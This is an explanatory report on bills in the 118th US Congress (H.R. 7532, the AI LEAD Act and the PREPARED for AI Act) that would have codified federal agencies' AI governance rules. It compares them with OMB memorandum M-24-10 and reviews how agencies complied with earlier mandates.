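# Bills in Congress to Write Federal Agency AI Rules into Law

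## What were agencies already required to do, and why write it into law?

In 2023 and 2024, members of both parties in the US Congress wrote bills that would have written into law rules for how federal agencies govern their use of artificial intelligence (AI). The main ones were the Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act (H.R. 7532) in the House of Representatives and two bills by Senator Gary Peters, the AI LEAD Act and the PREPARED for AI Act. None became law. Agencies already had rules to follow, most of them in memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies manage money, data and technology. How much the bills would have added depends on what those memoranda and two earlier statutes already required.

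Agencies use AI for many different purposes. The Commerce Department uses it to count seabirds in drone photographs, and the Department of Homeland Security uses it to look for border activity in camera and radar data. Both examples come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. By 2025 agencies had publicly reported more than 3,600 uses, about five times the 2023 figure, according to a Brookings Institution study (2026).

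### Memoranda, statutes and bills

An OMB memorandum is a numbered instruction to agency heads (M-24-10 is the tenth of fiscal year 2024). They must follow it, but OMB can replace it without asking Congress. The president signs an executive order, and a later president can revoke it just as easily. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or it reaches an expiry date set in its text. Codifying a rule means moving it from a memorandum or an order into a statute.

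OMB's power to issue binding memoranda comes from statute. In response to public comments on its draft AI guidance, OMB (2024) cited recent AI laws and its "longstanding authority to establish binding government-wide policies" on information technology.

A bill goes through a much longer process. A member introduces it in the House or the Senate, and the chamber refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. Bills on how agencies are run go to the House Oversight Committee or the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The committee can amend the bill and vote to report it, which means sending it to the full chamber, usually with a written report. Most reported bills never get a vote there. If one chamber passes the bill, the other must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.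 All of this must happen within one two-year Congress. When the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, every bill it had not finished expired, and sponsors who wanted to try again had to introduce new ones.

### The rules in force by late 2024

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. It set nine principles for agencies' use of AI, including that it be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored. The order also required agencies to list the ways they use AI in an AI use case inventory, update it every year and publish most of it. Each agency had to name a responsible official and plan how to retire systems that violated the principles.

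Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month and the Advancing American AI Act two years later. Both are now notes to the U.S. Code section titled *Responsibility of Director*. The 2020 Act required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies buy and use AI, and required each agency to publish either a plan for following that guidance or a statement that it uses no AI. It also created an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency, and required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to define a job category for AI work. The 2022 Act wrote the inventory into law. It also required OMB to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data, and to start four pilot projects.

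Several of these duties carry an end date. Counting from the day each Act became law, they run as follows.

| Duty | Act | First due | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Center of Excellence at GSA | 2020 | On enactment | 27 December 2025 |
| OMB guidance on buying and using AI | 2020 | 23 September 2021 | No end date, but the two-yearly updates stop after ten years, in 2036 by OMB's count |
| Agency plans for following the guidance | 2020 | 180 days after the guidance and each update | With the updates |
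| OPM job category and staffing forecasts | 2020 | June 2022 | One-off duty |
| Homeland Security policies on AI | 2022 | June 2023 | One-off duty |
| Contract safeguards | 2022 | 23 December 2023 | 23 December 2027 |
| Four pilot projects | 2022 | 23 December 2023 | 23 December 2027 |
| AI use case inventory | 2022 | 21 February 2023 | About 21 February 2028 |

The inventory clause matters most because the inventory is how outsiders learn what agencies do with AI. But the Act directs the head of OMB to require inventories from agencies for only five years, and it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Unless Congress extends the clause, starting in early 2028 the inventory will again depend on executive orders and memoranda.

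President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was far larger. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability put the total at about 150 requirements across more than 50 federal bodies in its report on H.R. 7532, *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024). Most did not concern agencies' own AI. On agencies' own AI, the order required every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) and the larger ones to set up governance boards, and it directed OMB to write the details. OMB did so in M-24-10, issued on 28 March 2024, and in M-24-18, on the purchase of AI, issued that September.

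### What M-24-10 demanded

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, set the requirements that the bills need to be compared with. It gave each agency 60 days to name a CAIO, who is responsible for the agency's use of AI and for managing the risks. An agency could choose an official who already had another job, such as its Chief Information Officer (CIO), if that person had significant expertise in AI. The 24 large departments and agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 (the "CFO Act agencies") also needed an AI governance board, with the deputy secretary as chair and the CAIO as vice-chair. The full board had to meet at least twice a year.

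The memorandum centres on two definitions. AI is "rights-impacting" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that has a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to important government services. AI is "safety-impacting" when its output produces an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. For each category, OMB listed fourteen purposes that it presumed to qualify. The safety list includes running the safety functions of a dam. The rights list includes deciding who gets a benefit, assessing the risk that an asylum seeker poses and identifying a suspect's face. Medical diagnosis is on both lists. A CAIO could rebut the presumption for a particular system, but only with a documented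 risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days.

For both kinds of AI, agencies had to follow nine minimum practices. Before use, they had to write an impact assessment, test the system in conditions close to real ones, and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Agencies were not to use the system unless its expected benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. During use, they had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, reduce any new ones, train the operators, keep human oversight of significant decisions, and publish a plain-language description of the system.

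Rights-impacting AI carried six more duties:

- to check for unequal performance across demographic groups and correct it;
- to consult the people affected;
- to keep watching for discrimination;
- to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them;
- to offer human review;
- to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable.

The dates were tight:

- 27 May 2024 for CAIOs and governance boards;
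- 24 September 2024 for compliance plans;
- 1 December 2024 for the minimum practices;
- 28 March 2025 for the large agencies' AI strategies.

An agency that missed the December deadline had to stop using the noncompliant AI unless it had an extension or a waiver. OMB could extend the deadline once, by up to a year, for a use that could not feasibly comply. A CAIO could waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary where the law allowed. The memorandum did not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices.

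Very little of this came from Congress. The 2020 Act required OMB to issue guidance, but its instructions on content are loose. The memorandum must inform agencies' policies, recommend ways to remove barriers, identify best practices against discrimination and supply a template for agency plans. Neither Act mentions a CAIO, a governance board, the rights and safety categories, the fifteen practices or the duty to switch off a system that fails them. The inventory and the compliance plans do have a statutory basis, but a later OMB could drop nearly everything else from its memorandum and still satisfy the 2020 Act.

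### The case for codifying and the case against

The simplest argument for codifying the rules is that a law would last longer than executive orders and memoranda. President Trump revoked Order 14110 after fifteen months, and in 2025 OMB replaced both of its 2024 memoranda. Requirements can survive a change of administration, though. The Atlantic Council notes that the replacement memoranda still require risk management for "high-impact" AI, and Order 13960 stayed in force after the president who signed it left office.

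The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability put more emphasis on consistency. It described recent directives as positive but "at times disjointed or contradictory", and wanted a single framework inside the existing law on federal information systems. For example, an official deciding what to list in the inventory has to reconcile three texts. Order 13960 exempts independent regulatory agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while the 2022 Act uses a broader definition of "agency" that includes them. M-24-10 adds an annual cycle and extra questions about risk.

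Supporters can also argue that a statute could strengthen enforcement. Some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 asked OMB for stronger consequences when agencies fail to comply. A statute lets Congress set its own standard, send auditors to check whether agencies meet it, and tie funding or conditions to the results.

The first argument against codifying the rules is rigidity. A memorandum can change in weeks, but a mistaken definition in a statute may remain for years. Congress has already partly dealt with this by setting a duty and leaving the details to OMB. Both Acts borrow their definition of AI from a 2018 defence law. M-24-10 repeats that definition, then adds that it excludes software that only follows rules written by people and that no system is too simple to count as AI. OMB was able to make those refinements without a new law, but the Treasury Department still complained in its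 compliance plan that the definitions kept changing.

Another worry is that a new Act would duplicate existing ones and make the rules less consistent. If the old Acts stay in place, there is one more text to reconcile, so a bill has to repeal as well as enact. A law could also burden agencies that want to adopt AI. Even the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, arguing for its own bill, warned that simple automation tools should not need the same controls as a large language model with access to sensitive data. If the line between them is drawn badly, it is harder to correct in a statute than in a memorandum.

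### How agencies obeyed the earlier mandates

The 2020 Act shows that statutory force is not enough to secure compliance. It required OMB to release draft guidance to the public by 25 June 2021 and issue the final memorandum to agencies by 23 September 2021. GAO found in November 2023 that OMB had still not issued the memorandum and could give no date for it. OMB released a draft that month in response to Order 14110, and issued the final version, M-24-10, two and a half years late. Agencies had 180 days from the final memorandum to publish their plans, so none had to publish one until OMB acted. The Act sets no penalty for missing any of these deadlines. OMB was also late with the contract safeguards required by the 2022 Act. Three months after that deadline, OMB still wrote in M-24-10 that it "will" develop them.

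GAO's review ran from April 2022 to December 2023. The auditors compared documents from 23 of the 24 CFO Act agencies, all but Defense, with 18 requirements from the 2020 Act, Order 13960, a 2019 order on AI leadership (13859) and an OMB memorandum on regulating AI. Ten agencies had met every requirement that applied to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty had sent OMB inventories, listing 1,241 AI uses in total, but only five inventories were complete and accurate. Nine agencies had listed research projects that did not belong there, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

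Stanford researchers had found worse results a year earlier. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) divided the 2020 Act and the two executive orders into 45 requirements and searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that agencies had met them. They could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent. Of 220 agencies that might have been required to publish an inventory, 76 percent had not done so, either on their own or through a parent department. Nearly half of the agencies with known uses of machine learning had published no inventory. Of 41 agencies that were probably required to produce a plan for regulating AI under the 2019 order, five had posted one.

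These figures probably make compliance look worse than it was. Many of the 220 are small and may have had no AI to list, and a search of public sources misses whatever agencies did in private. Lawrence and colleagues reported that none of the 2020 Act's four dated duties had been met, but GAO, which could ask for internal documents, found that OPM had sent Congress its plan for the AI job category in December 2021, after the deadline. The count of 41 is also a guess, because the researchers asked which agencies the 2019 order covered and got no answer. GAO later learned that the White House science office had not told the 14 agencies it picked, out of the 23 GAO reviewed, that the order applied to them, so they could hardly have obeyed it.

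Compliance improved in 2024. In its second *Artificial Intelligence* review, GAO checked 13 management and staffing requirements from Order 14110 and found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 by that June. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) assessed compliance with M-24-10 in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, using public data up to 20 October 2024. Of 35 large agencies, 33 had publicly named their CAIO and 30 (86 percent) had posted a compliance plan or a statement that they used no AI, although only 22 had done so by the deadline. They compared that 86 percent with the 12 percent that had published plans under the 2019 order. The two groups of agencies differ, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that compliance rose.

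The compliance plan had been a statutory duty since 2020, but agencies produced it only after an executive order pushed OMB into writing the memorandum. Executive orders don't guarantee compliance either, given how agencies treated the two earlier ones, so the legal form of the duty does not explain why agencies acted in 2024. The 2024 effort differed in having White House attention, short deadlines, and a named official in each agency. GAO also audits duties that are not statutory, as both of its reviews covered executive orders, which somewhat weakens the enforcement argument for legislation.

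The 2024 numbers also do not show whether agencies tested the systems that matter most, because Wang and colleagues counted officials and documents, and their data stop six weeks before the minimum practices fell due. Of the 80 CAIOs they identified across 266 agencies, 89 percent held another post at the same time. About two-thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for money specifically for AI in their 2025 budgets, and the Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement. Writing this requirement into law would make it last longer without funding the staff to carry it out.

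Lawrence and colleagues thought mandates would work better if they stated which agencies and sub-agencies must comply, which AI is covered, and how to interpret an agency's silence. They also asked Congress for money to hire technical experts, and asked senior officials to use the requirements to plan rather than treat them as a checklist. Congress can clarify mandates and provide money by statute, but it is much harder to legislate how officials approach the requirements.

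## What would the House bill of 2024 have required?

The Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act (H.R. 7532) would have clarified several of these mandates without adding money for them. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, introduced it on 5 March 2024, and the committee approved a lightly amended text two days later. The cosponsors were Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat; Republicans Nancy Mace, Clay Higgins and Nicholas Langworthy; and Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Gerald Connolly and Ro Khanna.

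The bill would have added seven sections, numbered 3591 to 3597, to the chapter of the U.S. Code on federal information policy, which already covers computer security and the duties of chief information officers. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability wanted AI rules to be part of the existing system for managing information technology.

### Nine purposes and OMB's powers

Section 3591 sets out nine purposes, which follow the nine principles of Executive Order 13960 in sequence. Agencies' AI should be lawful, worth its risks, used as its developers intended, secure, explainable and under clearly assigned human responsibility. Agencies should test it regularly and be able to switch it off. They should also tell the public about it and check that their safeguards work. The bill adds a few aims that the order lacks, such as engaging with affected communities. The purposes are general.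 For example, one is that public benefits should "significantly outweigh the risks", but the bill sets no procedure for comparing them.

Section 3593 would have required OMB to turn the purposes into rules. Within a year of enactment, OMB would have had to issue guidance on buying AI, protecting training data and algorithms from tampering, removing barriers to adoption, and preventing unlawful discrimination. It would also have had to define high-risk AI, set a format for charters, and explain how agencies should notify people and handle appeals. OMB would have reviewed the guidance every two years for ten years, and periodically after that.

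For enforcement, the bill also refers OMB to its existing power under federal technology law to recommend a cut to an agency's technology budget or restrict the money available for it. The bill has no provision for OMB itself being late, as it was with the guidance that the 2020 Act required. Agencies must follow OMB's guidance when writing their charters, so late guidance could delay the whole scheme.

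### Which systems need a charter

The main new duty, in section 3595, would have been to write AI governance charters, public documents that each describe a single AI system. An agency would have had to write one for every system it used that was high-risk under OMB's definition, and for every system that was trained on, used or produced records about individuals.

OMB could base its definition of "high-risk" on the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories in M-24-10 or choose a much narrower one, and could revise it later. It could not narrow the records test, which is in the bill itself. That test applies whatever the system does with the records, so a tool that sorts employees' leave requests would need a charter, as would a model that helps decide who gets a pension. AI built into other software would also count. The committee wanted lighter controls for simple tools, but the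 records test has no exception for them.

The test takes its definitions from the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers only US citizens and lawful permanent residents. A system that uses only asylum seekers' files would therefore need a charter only if OMB's definition of high-risk included it.

The bill would have exempted systems used solely for research or development. It would also have exempted national security systems, provided the agency kept a complete and current charter that it did not publish.

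### An illustration: flagging benefit claims

In a hypothetical case, an agency that pays disability benefits buys a model that a contractor trained on past claimants' records. The model flags some new claims, and an employee checks each flagged claim by hand before deciding it. The bill would have required the agency to have a charter whether or not the system counted as high-risk, because the contractor used claimants' records.

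Contractors hold much of the information an agency needs for the charter, so the bill calls for a change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing, within six months of OMB's first guidance. The change would require any contractor or subcontractor that builds, provides, operates or maintains an AI system for an agency to supply that information. It would apply only to contracts signed on or after the date of enactment, so an agency with an older contract might have to negotiate for the information.

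The agency then writes the charter, which has seven parts.

| What the charter must contain | What the agency might write |
|---|---|
| Name, purposes and office, with contacts for the officials responsible for outputs and maintenance | Claim Review Model; flags disability claims for manual checks; claims office; a branch chief and an engineer, both named |
| Who developed, manages and operates it, and under which contract or grant | The contractor's name and the contract number |
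| Types of data used in training and testing; a list of audits and risk assessments | Ten years of decided claims; one bias test, with the tester's contact details |
| Continuing tests and monitoring, how often and by whom | A check every quarter by the agency's data office |
| Start date; how the system informs decisions; who else relies on them; notice and appeal process | In use from 1 March; the employee sees the flag before deciding; a state agency relies on the decisions |
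| Data that the system produces, and who else uses them | A score for each claim, not public, shared with fraud investigators |
| Records on individuals, with the Privacy Act notice for each set | The claims database and its notice |

The charter describes the training data but does not include them. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability cited researchers at the University of Copenhagen, who found that such data often contain personal information that an agency cannot release. In those cases, documentation has to take the place of access. If a description of the data is unavailable, the agency can explain why instead. This could happen often with commercial models whose developers keep their training data secret.

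A more serious weakness is that the charter lists audits and tests but need not give their results. The committee's summary mentions performance metrics and an annual review, but the bill's text requires neither. The benefits agency could therefore publish a complete charter even if its model flagged the wrong people.

The agency would have had to publish the charter before using the model. It would have had to post the charter on its own AI webpage, give notice in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal), and send a copy to GSA. Under section 3596, GSA would have run the Federal AI System Inventory, a single public website where anyone could search the charters or download them in bulk.

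There are three ways to keep a charter, or parts of it, from the public:

- The agency head can waive publication with OMB's advance approval, after notifying Congress and the agency's inspector general, who is its internal watchdog. The bill does not limit the grounds for a waiver.
- An agency can send a charter to OMB, Congress and the inspector general instead of publishing it, to protect classified information.
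- An agency can leave out anything that it could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, such as a contractor's trade secrets. It needs no waiver for this.

If the contractor later retrains the model, the agency must update the charter "not less than 30 days after" the change. Read literally, this sets a minimum wait and no deadline. The drafters presumably meant to require a new charter within 30 days, as the committee's summary describes. The mistake was in the text that Comer introduced, which AGORA's *Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act* (2024) preserves, and the committee's amendment did not correct it.

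### Notice and appeal

Suppose that the model flags a claim and the employee rejects it. Section 3594 requires the agency to have procedures for notifying people or organisations affected by a determination that AI made alone or "substantively and meaningfully informed, augmented, or assisted". Whether this claimant gets a notice depends on how the employee used the flag. If the employee saw the score and gave it weight, the duty applies. If the flag only routed the file to the employee, who then decided it afresh, the agency could argue that the model did not inform the decision. It could also argue that a flag is not a determination, even if it delays payment by months. OMB would have to settle both points in its guidance.

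The agency must also adjust its appeals process so that the claimant can get "an alternative review independent of" the AI system. Here, an employee who has not seen the score could review the claim again. However, the agency must change the process only "as necessary and appropriate", and the bill gives no specific remedy to a claimant who never receives a notice.

These clauses came from an earlier bill, the Transparent Automated Governance (TAG) Act. Higgins introduced the House version in December 2023 as a companion to a bipartisan Senate bill, according to Washington Technology's *House Oversight leaders introduce government AI transparency bill* (2024). The Office of Congressman Clay Higgins (2024) described the review as a human review process, but H.R. 7532 requires only that it be independent of the AI system. Higgins feared that the government would use AI "to control and restrict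 the American people". Raskin, who supported the same text, spoke of fair and impartial treatment for all.

### Who checks compliance

Section 3597 requires each agency's inspector general to evaluate its AI governance within two years of enactment and every two years after that. The evaluation must cover whether every system that needs a charter has one, whether the agency kept its charters up to date, and whether it used the exemptions properly. The report goes to the agency head, OMB and the two oversight committees in Congress, but the bill does not require anyone to publish it. GAO must also report to Congress periodically, including on whether the rules have kept up with the technology.

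This is how an outsider would most likely learn that one of the benefits agency's charters is missing or wrong. But the first evaluation could come too early to find much. Even if OMB met its one-year deadline, the new purchasing rules could arrive only six months before the inspectors' first reports were due.

### Where the bill departs from M-24-10

The committee voted three weeks before OMB issued the final M-24-10, but OMB had published a draft in November 2023. Washington Technology noted that the draft already included notices and remedies for people affected by AI-influenced decisions. The bill's drafters therefore knew roughly what OMB intended and departed from it in several places.

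The bill makes the CIO accountable for compliance and creates no CAIO or governance board. The difference may have been small, since a CIO could already serve as CAIO. The bill also requires the CIO to work with other senior officials whom the agency head designates, so an agency could have kept its CAIO. But the bill doesn't require any expertise in AI, whereas M-24-10 required CAIOs to have significant expertise.

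The bill requires more disclosure than M-24-10 did. M-24-10 called for a plain-language description of each rights-impacting or safety-impacting system, while a charter under the bill also covers the contract, the training data and the officials responsible. M-24-10 required notice only when rights-impacting AI had contributed to a decision against someone. The bill requires it for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not the system is high-risk.

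The bill is much weaker on safeguards and has no equivalent of M-24-10's minimum practices. It requires agency officials to reduce risks "to an acceptable level" but does not define that level. It gives people no chance to opt out in favour of a human, and it sets no date by which an agency must stop using a system that falls short. OMB could have added these safeguards in its guidance, but a later OMB could have removed them.

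### Which earlier laws it would repeal

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Comer told the committee the disjointed rules were a problem for industry as well as for agencies. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2024), he presented the bill as a baseline for future transparency. The committee also quoted the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, which had found the information in agencies' AI inventories "inconsistent and unclear".

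The bill would have repealed section 104 of the 2020 Act, which requires OMB's guidance and the agency plans, and restated both duties in its new sections. It would also have repealed two subsections of the 2022 Act, one listing what OMB must consider when it writes that guidance and the other requiring the contract safeguards. The bill would have restated the safeguards without their existing expiry date.

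The bill would have left the rest of both Acts in place, including the AI use case inventory, so the rules would not quite have been in one text. Charters and agency plans refer to that inventory, but the bill does not extend it past early 2028. After that, charters would still have been required by law, but systems that did not need one could have disappeared from public view. The bill also mistakenly directs OMB to use a working group established under a subsection that it repeals.

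### The vote, the cost and the reception

Members of both parties praised the bill at the committee's meeting on 7 March 2024, MeriTalk reported, and the committee approved it by 36 votes to 3. Seventeen Republicans and 19 Democrats voted in favour, and eight members did not vote (House Oversight Committee, 2024). The three votes against came from Republicans Scott Perry, Lauren Boebert and Anna Paulina Luna. The committee's report on the bill contains no dissenting views, so it does not explain their votes.

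The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put this bill's cost at $6 million from 2024 to 2029, including $4 million in 2025. Its estimate, which the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability printed in the report, covers the charters and the reviews. CBO expected existing executive orders and memoranda to satisfy most of the bill's other requirements.

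The figure looks low. Divided among the 3,600 uses of AI that agencies had reported by 2025, it comes to less than $1,700 each, and part of it would have paid for the inspectors' reports. Not every use would have needed a charter, and agencies already had some of the information. But CBO also assumed that the executive branch would keep its own rules. If a later administration had dropped them, the statute would still have required agencies to do the work, and the law would have cost more than CBO forecast.

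NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, supported the bill. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, said in *House Oversight's Federal AI Governance & Transparency Act Is Right Approach* that the bill added needed safeguards "without overly constraining innovation". NetChoice particularly praised the public charters and the inspector general reviews, but wrote that the bill had "some edges that need to be smoothed out", which it did not name. The committee's amendment came a day later and made only what the committee called technical changes. One removed the word "group" from the clause on who can seek an alternative review, leaving individuals and entities.

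## What would Senator Peters's bills have required?

The House bill relied mainly on published documents to control agencies' use of AI. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, first proposed creating the posts and boards responsible for AI, in his AI LEAD Act of 2023. His PREPARED for AI Act of 2024 set out what those officials would have to do before an agency used a risky system.

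### The AI LEAD Act

Peters introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2293) with John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, on 13 July 2023. No government-wide rule required a chief AI officer at the time, because M-24-10 was still eight months away. The committee rewrote the bill before approving it on 26 July.

The rewritten text would have given every agency 45 days to designate a chief AI officer (CAIO). At the 24 large agencies, the CAIO would have had to rank above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. Each CAIO would have reviewed systems already in use for potential harm and written a risk management plan, with a procedure for sorting the agency's AI uses by risk and guidance on uses to avoid altogether. Agencies could have given the post to someone with another job, as they usually did later under M-24-10, but they would have had to describe the other duties to Congress within 60 days.

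OMB would have had 90 days to set up a council of the large agencies' CAIOs, chaired by the OMB director. Each large agency would have needed an AI coordination board led by its CAIO. M-24-10 later made the deputy secretary chair of the equivalent board, and a deputy secretary has more power than a CAIO to settle disputes between offices. Every agency would have had to write an AI strategy covering 13 topics, but the bill set no deadline and did not require agencies to publish their strategies.

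The original bill had the council's members mostly share experience and coordinate projects. The committee's rewrite also had them oversee compliance with government-wide rules, including the inventory, although they were the officials responsible for complying. The committee weakened the boards, renaming them from "governance" to "coordination" boards and making their list of members optional.

The original Act would have lapsed after ten years. The rewrite would have required OMB to issue, within five years, a directive updating agencies' AI leadership roles, and the Act would have lapsed 90 days after the directive was issued. OMB could therefore have ended the Act in its first year by issuing the directive early, or kept it in force longer by issuing the directive late.

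Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, opposed the bill. The Washington Times (2023) reported his warning that the new officers would be the same people who approve of taking down "constitutionally protected speech". He also argued that agencies should not get new funds for the posts, according to MeriTalk. His amendment would have reopened the plan after two years, required the administration to use existing funds, and required yearly training for the officers on the risks of censorship and surveillance. Peters thought two years was too short but was willing to work on the training requirement.

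The bill's text gives Paul's objections only limited support. A CAIO's duties concern the agency's own AI, though an agency could use AI to flag online posts, and its CAIO would have had a say in that use. The bill authorises no spending, and the rewritten version changed "hire or designate" a CAIO to "designate". The committee rejected Paul's amendment and approved the bill 10 to 2, with support from both parties.

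Representatives Gerald Connolly, a Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, introduced a House companion (H.R. 8756) in June 2024. The full title of the House bill, *To establish the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council*, already refers to "Coordination Boards", so its drafters probably worked from the Senate committee's version.

Peters had introduced a smaller bill, the AI Leadership Training Act (S. 1564), in May 2023. It would have set up new AI training programmes at federal agencies, according to the Politico profile in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *ICYMI*. The committee approved this bill too and filed its report that November.

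### The PREPARED for AI Act and how the committee narrowed it

None of this set a test that an AI system had to pass. Government Executive (2024) noted that Peters had signalled support at a September 2023 hearing for writing guidance on AI purchasing into law. On 11 June 2024 he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) (S. 4495). M-24-10 was already in force, and the bill borrowed much of its structure, including CAIOs in every agency the bill covered and governance boards in the large ones.

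The committee replaced the text on 31 July with a narrower one.

| Subject | As introduced in June | As amended in July |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Unacceptable, high, medium and low | High risk or not |
| Independent regulatory agencies | Covered | Left out |
| Documents from suppliers | Basic set at the CAIO's discretion; fuller set for medium and high risk | High-risk uses only |
| Evidence of performance | Accuracy and fairness figures, with test results | A description of the test methods |
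| Contract term on stopping | The agency has the right to suspend use | The agency "may consider" suspending use |
| Start of safeguards before use | One year after enactment | 18 months after enactment |

The original would also have required suppliers to estimate the energy their AI consumed and, for riskier uses, to report the model's parameter count. Neither figure would help an agency much in judging whether a system treats people correctly, so dropping them did little harm. Dropping the test results did more harm, leaving the bill with the same gap as the House bill's charters.

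Some of the changes made the bill stricter. The new text required agencies to weigh benefits against risks before using an AI system. It also required them to publish an unclassified summary of each use that they kept out of the public inventory. A clause meant to exempt suppliers' documents from the Freedom of Information Act was dropped.

The amended text's definition of high-risk uses closely follows M-24-10's rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories, including the condition that the AI's output be a principal basis for the decision. Agencies could add other uses.

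### A translation tool for asylum cases

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on the bill, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024), cites press accounts of an asylum case to show why the bill was needed. According to the committee, an immigration court used an AI translation tool that was poorly trained in languages other than English, and an inaccurate translation led to the wrongful denial of asylum to an Afghan refugee who spoke Pashto.

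Under the bill, the Justice Department, which runs the immigration courts, would need a chief AI officer and a governance board before buying such a tool. Starting 120 days after enactment, a large agency without them could not buy or develop any AI.

The CAIO would then have to decide whether the use was high-risk. Losing an asylum case plainly has a legal effect, but the department could argue that the principal basis for the decision is the judge's view of all the evidence, not the translation. That argument would be harder to make if the case depended on a contradiction between two translated statements. Unlike M-24-10, the bill has no list of uses presumed to qualify. The original text referred to outputs that "are presumed to serve" as a principal basis, but the committee deleted the presumption. If the CAIO decided that the use was not high-risk, most of the safeguards would not apply.

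If the tool was high-risk, the contract would have to require the supplier to disclose what it built the tool for, which might be business e-mail rather than sworn testimony. The supplier would also have to keep applicants' statements separate from its other data, and the contract would have to protect those statements from unauthorised use in training commercial products. The supplier would have to follow the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body.

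The supplier would then give the department documents describing the types of data used to train the tool, its expected biases, how it was evaluated and its known limitations. This step had the best chance of preventing the harm, because a supplier that knew its tool was weak in Pashto would have to say so. The CAIO would decide whether the documents were good enough.

Before using the tool, the department would have to test it in a real-world setting, set rules for human involvement and plain-language notice, and train staff on when to disregard its output. It would also consult affected communities if appropriate. But the bill sets no passing score and does not require separate results for each language, so the overall results could look good because of accurate Spanish translations even if the Pashto translations were poor.

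As the last step before using a system, an agency would have to determine whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Under M-24-10, agencies were not to use a system that failed this comparison. The bill provides only that if a system fails and the agency cannot reduce the risks, the agency "may decide to reevaluate" the use.

After that, the CAIO would have to monitor the tool, keep a procedure for shutting it down and review the safeguards at least once a year. A wrongful denial caused by a mistranslation would count as an "adverse outcome". The department would have to report it to the supplier and act to fix the problem, and OMB's procedures would have to ensure that other agencies learned of it. The agency head could waive the report and the fix for a particular case by giving written reasons and notifying OMB in advance. The bill would not require the department to tell the refugee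 about the error or reopen the case.

The bill would also cover only AI that an agency builds, buys or uses, so it would not protect an applicant who ran a statement through a free translation app before filing it.

The committee's report cites two other harms, and the bill would probably have covered neither. In one, an addiction-risk model used in several states led to patients in severe pain being refused painkillers. In the other, a mortgage algorithm turned down applicants of colour whose backgrounds were similar to those of white applicants. Government-sponsored companies use that algorithm, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency oversees them. The U.S. Code lists that agency as an independent regulator, so the July amendment took it out of the bill.

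### Banned uses, waivers and older systems

The bill would have banned three uses of AI:

- mapping a person's facial features to emotions and potentially acting against the person;
- inferring traits such as race, political opinion or sexual orientation from biometric data and acting against the person as a result;
- scoring people's trustworthiness or social standing from their behaviour in many settings, in a way that may lead to discrimination.

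The July text exempted age estimation in child sexual abuse investigations from the biometric ban. It also removed a fourth ban, on any use that an agency had classified as an unacceptable risk. The remaining bans are narrow. The first ban covers faces but not voices, and none would stop an agency from using facial recognition to identify someone.

Agency heads and their deputies could waive the safeguards before use, but not the bans. The original text allowed a waiver only when it served national security and the safeguard would also raise overall risks or seriously impede critical operations. Under the amended text, any one of those reasons was enough, but the committee also made waivers harder to keep. The agency would have to send each waiver to Congress and OMB within 15 days with a plan to comply, and OMB would have to check whether the agency had granted it properly. After a year,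 the agency would have to comply or stop using the system, whereas the original text allowed renewal. The waiver rules would have mattered most to defence and intelligence agencies because the bill, unlike M-24-10, has no general exemption for national security systems.

The bill's deadlines for AI systems already in use conflict. Agencies would have had 270 days to bring these systems under its safeguards but a year to decide which systems were high-risk, and the safeguards required before use would not have taken effect for 18 months. The bill would also have kept the 2022 Act's contract safeguards alongside its own. The original text gave the bill priority over any conflicting OMB guidance on those safeguards, but the committee deleted that clause.

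### Purchasing pilots and cost

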